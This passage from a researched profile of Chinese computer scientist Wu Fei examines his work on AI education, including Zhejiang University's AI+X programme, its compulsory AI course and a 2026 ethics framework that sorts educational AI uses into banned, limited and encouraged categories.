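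Wu also wrote *走进人工智能*, a popular introduction to AI. *人人学AI，怎么教才对* (Ji, 2025), a Zhejiang Daily report on AI courses, briefly describes the book. The book's motto is to know what AI means, grasp its principles, keep its rules and put it into practice. The four themes in the description are AI's history, its techniques, research across disciplines and the training of talent. Ethics is not among them, though "keep its rules" could refer to it. The book is probably the print version of an audiobook for schoolchildren that listeners had played more than 100,000 times by 2022, according to Zhejiang University.

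### Why students of every subject should learn AI

On 22 January 2019 Wu lectured at a seminar on the national science foundation's grants for educational technology. In his slides, *交叉汇聚推动人工智能创新发展* (2019), he argued that AI is too broad for computer science alone and needs new mathematics, models of cognition that a computer can run, methods from control and game theory, and support from the humanities and social sciences. He illustrated this with the open problems of common sense, learning how to learn, and causal reasoning. For the last two he drew on neuroscience, including research on how dopamine guides learning.

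Ethics is almost absent from the slides. It comes up in the aims of a new computing college at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which Wu presented as a model because half of its 50 new academic posts would be shared with other departments. But his audience was seeking research grants, and he finished with tips on writing proposals. He may also have made points that are not on the slides.

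Wu uses the term AI+X throughout his later work, but he did not coin it. His slides quote the 2017 plan, in which the State Council asked universities to combine AI with subjects such as mathematics, psychology, sociology and law. Wu has since spent much of his career carrying out that request. His enthusiasm may well be sincere, but it is hard to separate from his duties as an adviser and administrator.

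The main result is the AI+X programme, a set of extra courses for students outside computing. Zhejiang University, Fudan, Shanghai Jiao Tong, Nanjing, Tongji and the University of Science and Technology of China launched it in January 2021 with Huawei, Baidu and SenseTime. According to the nomination form that Zhejiang University published that year, 300 students took the first round of courses. By April 2022, 66 had received certificates, though students could take up to two years to finish. Wu and two colleagues described the programme in *Communications of the ACM* in November 2021.

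Students practise on Zhihai, an online platform that Wu's institute launched in 2020. He told Zhejiang University that students who find existing algorithms inadequate for a real problem "will explore new methods", and that this makes them passionate about research. One project the university cites uses telephone records to estimate how likely migrant workers are to integrate into city neighbourhoods. That is a useful question for a city government, but phone records can show where people go and whom they know. The university called such projects "brilliant ideas" without mentioning where the records came from or whether the workers had agreed to their use.

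Ethics has since become a somewhat larger part of the programme. In 2023 Chen listed AI ethics as one of ten interdisciplinary electives, alongside pharmacy and finance. Zhejiang University's *2025 年“AI + X”微专业培养方案* (2025) made a one-credit ethics course compulsory, out of a minimum of 15 credits. Students can take a course on ethics and safety from Zhejiang University or one on applications and ethics from Nanjing University. They must also earn two credits, twice the ethics requirement, from courses given by companies such as Huawei, Alibaba and Nvidia. The 2025 plan does not name Wu, and the decision to require ethics may not have been his.

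Zhejiang University went further in 2024 and made a course called "Foundations of AI" compulsory for all undergraduates. Wu, who heads the undergraduate school, explained why to Ji in June 2025, saying, "We teach what society needs." He added that it would be wrong for everyone outside to be talking about AI while his students had no way to learn about it at university. Before the course existed, at least a dozen of the university's schools had phoned him to ask for computing teachers.

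Wu was once less open to students from outside computing. A chemistry undergraduate emailed him in December 2019 to ask how to use AI to make drugs, and later applied to do a doctorate with him. Wu turned him down at first, thinking the technical barriers were too high for someone without a related degree. He relented when the student showed him research on drug synthesis and the AI courses he had taken, including AI+X. The student became the first person without a computing degree whom Wu accepted straight into an AI doctorate. Wu changed his mind because of evidence, though one gifted student proves little about a course for everybody.

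The compulsory course comes in three versions. Nearly 3,000 students took it in spring 2025, and only a few of the 67 teachers came from computing. A museum researcher who taught the humanities version spent five or six hours preparing each 90-minute class. The leader of that version used him to test the shared textbook and slides, reasoning that they were ready if he could teach from them. In 2019 Wu warned that AI teaching could become fragmented and hollow, and the common textbook and exams are a sensible precaution against that.

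The stated goals of the three versions are more questionable. Science, engineering and medical students are meant to learn to create new knowledge, social scientists to solve problems with AI, and humanities students to think critically about it. If teachers take these goals literally, the students most likely to build AI systems will get the least practice in questioning them. Teachers may not take the goals literally, since each is a single phrase and students can choose a harder version.

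Ji reported lively classes and full rooms at eight in the morning, but no measurements of what students had learned. The university surveyed 901 new students in late 2024, and about 86% had never studied AI, even though Wu's high-school book had been out for almost five years. Many pupils probably skip the module because it is optional, which strengthens his case for a compulsory course.

Wu is the reform's best-known spokesman, but he did not design all of it. In December 2024 the Zhejiang education department approved a provincial project on the ideas and curriculum behind general AI education. Sun Lingyun leads the project, and Wu is not among its four other participants. The university also published a "red book" on the AI literacy of university students, *大学生人工智能素养红皮书*, in 2024. Ji mentioned it without saying who wrote it, so it is not safe evidence of Wu's views.

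His most recent comments are in Hangzhou Net's *让AI回到“人”的尺度* (2026), a feature of 27 October on people's place in the city's AI boom. "Without AI, we will struggle to take a single step," he said. He said interdisciplinary teaching helps students find connections between AI and their own subject. By then the university had 220 interdisciplinary AI courses, and its plan for AI in teaching covered understanding AI, using it, innovating with it and governing it well.

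Wu also spoke about ethical norms, and urged young people to "hold to the bottom line of civilisation" and cultivate a humanistic spirit. This is his clearest personal statement on ethics, but it is very general. He asked for good character from the people who will use and build AI, and the article doesn't quote him on what companies or officials owe the public. The article celebrates Hangzhou, so the reporter had little reason to press him.

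Wu's position on teaching AI to everyone is well within official policy. Economic Daily's *AI进课堂，如何坚守教育本质？* (2026) reported that in April the Education Ministry and four other departments issued a plan for AI education at every level of schooling and among the general public by 2030.

### Cheating and independent thought

Wu was more specific in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Education* (2026), which he wrote with 19 scholars from Zhejiang University, Beijing Normal University and the Chinese University of Hong Kong. His name comes first among the Zhejiang authors. Chen Jingyuan and Kuang Kun are also listed, so this Wu Fei is almost certainly the computer scientist and not his namesake. Two expert committees issued the joint statement in Hangzhou as a voluntary reference that schools anywhere can use to write their own rules.

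Wu and his co-authors worried most about students who stop thinking for themselves. They wanted a person to start each task, AI to assist, and a person to check the result and make the decision. They sorted uses of AI into three categories, which look like this for university students:

| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Banned | Exams and professional certification; writing the original core chapters of a thesis; tasks that call for difficult ethical reasoning, such as clinical diagnosis or legal analysis |
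| Limited | Sorting literature and finding errors in code, while students devise hypotheses, critical analysis and core algorithms themselves |
| Encouraged | Finding links between fields of knowledge; designing complex systems together with AI |

Wu and his co-authors asked for strict physical or technical barriers against banned uses. An exam hall can provide those, but a student writing a thesis at home can ask a chatbot for a chapter without anyone noticing. Their partial answer was that students should disclose how they used AI, and teachers should look at work in progress and question students in person. An oral exam is a good test of whether a student understands their thesis, but it takes a lot of staff time.

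To guard against false accusations, the framework bars universities from finding a student guilty of misconduct based on an AI detector alone. A university must examine other evidence, have a person review the case, and let the student respond and appeal. This is one of the framework's best rules, because a student who wrote every word has no easy way to disprove a detector's score.

The ban on using AI for clinical diagnosis may be difficult to apply. Economic Daily described AI systems that already guide medical students' clinical decisions in real time. Future doctors who will work with such systems need to practice using them and to be able to notice their errors. Schools could meet both needs by allowing AI in some training sessions and excluding it from assessment, but the framework leaves them to decide where it is allowed.

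Wu and his co-authors also addressed several questions that the papers on court software left open. Under their framework, people affected by an important decision in education should know that an algorithm played a part and understand its basic logic. Admissions, grading and disciplinary decisions need human review. Teachers are responsible if they accept an AI's output without checking it, schools are responsible if they adopt AI carelessly, and suppliers must fix defects. Much of this would suit a courtroom equally well, but the framework applies only to education, and Wu may think that judges need different rules.

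The 2026 framework's rules on data differ in emphasis from Wu's 2019 lecture. In his slides, Wu promoted "computable education", the use of data and simulation to study how people learn, and did not mention consent. Under the framework, schools should collect as little data as possible, delete or anonymise records of classroom behaviour once they have served their purpose, and not reuse them for anything beyond the original educational aim. Students may refuse collection that isn't necessary, and guardians must approve it for minors. Strictly applied, these rules would limit the kind of research Wu recommended in 2019. The framework has 20 authors, however, so the change of emphasis may not be Wu's.

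The weakest claim in the conclusion is that AI is "neutral" and that institutions determine whether it narrows or widens inequality. Wu and his co-authors are right that access, cost and teacher training matter a great deal. But a biased model is not neutral, even if a good institution can catch its mistakes. Elsewhere in the same text they warned of hidden bias inside models, and Wu's own team had found that a model favoured plaintiffs before any court used it.

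### Generative AI, jobs and long-term risk

Most of what Wu has written or co-written on generative AI is in the framework. He and his co-authors attributed the facts that generative AI invents to its reliance on statistical prediction. They wrote that current systems lack human common sense and find it hard to grasp the causes behind what happens in education. Wu had listed common sense and causal reasoning as open problems in 2019, when he quoted the saying that common sense is the "dark matter" of AI. He also described an American military research programme that aimed to match the general knowledge of an average adult.

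Chatbots now answer most questions of that kind easily, so the claim about common sense is too broad for 2026. The case for human review does not depend on that claim, because a model that reasons well can still invent a reference, or misjudge a pupil when given only the pupil's test scores.

Wu's closest remark on jobs is that universities should teach what society needs. This assumes that a university can predict what society will need when its students graduate. Economic Daily cited a late 2025 report by Peking University's National School of Development and the recruitment company Zhaopin, which attributed mismatches in the labour market to technology changing faster than people's skills. Most universities revise their courses slowly. The head of a vocational college in Shandong told the newspaper that AI was hitting the "vocation" in vocational education. An AI course may help students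 adapt, and more than 80% of the humanities and medical students in Ji's report hoped it would help their careers. But Wu did not tell Ji or Hangzhou Net which jobs he expects to disappear, or what should happen to workers who have already left university.

Neither interview quotes him on regulation, although he may have discussed it elsewhere. He and his co-authors came closest to the subject in the framework, where they wanted suppliers to be liable for failing to design safeguards against misuse. They also proposed that education authorities lead a review of the three categories every one or two years, with teachers, students and the public taking part. A use could move from "banned" to "limited" only after a trial had shown it to be safe.

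Under the only provision on long-term risk, a major technical breakthrough, such as an advance in artificial general intelligence, should trigger an emergency review of which uses schools allow. Wu and his co-authors did not discuss whether people could lose control of such a system. The 2019 slides refer to long-term concerns about AI only in the title of someone else's article, which appears in the contents list of a journal's first issue.
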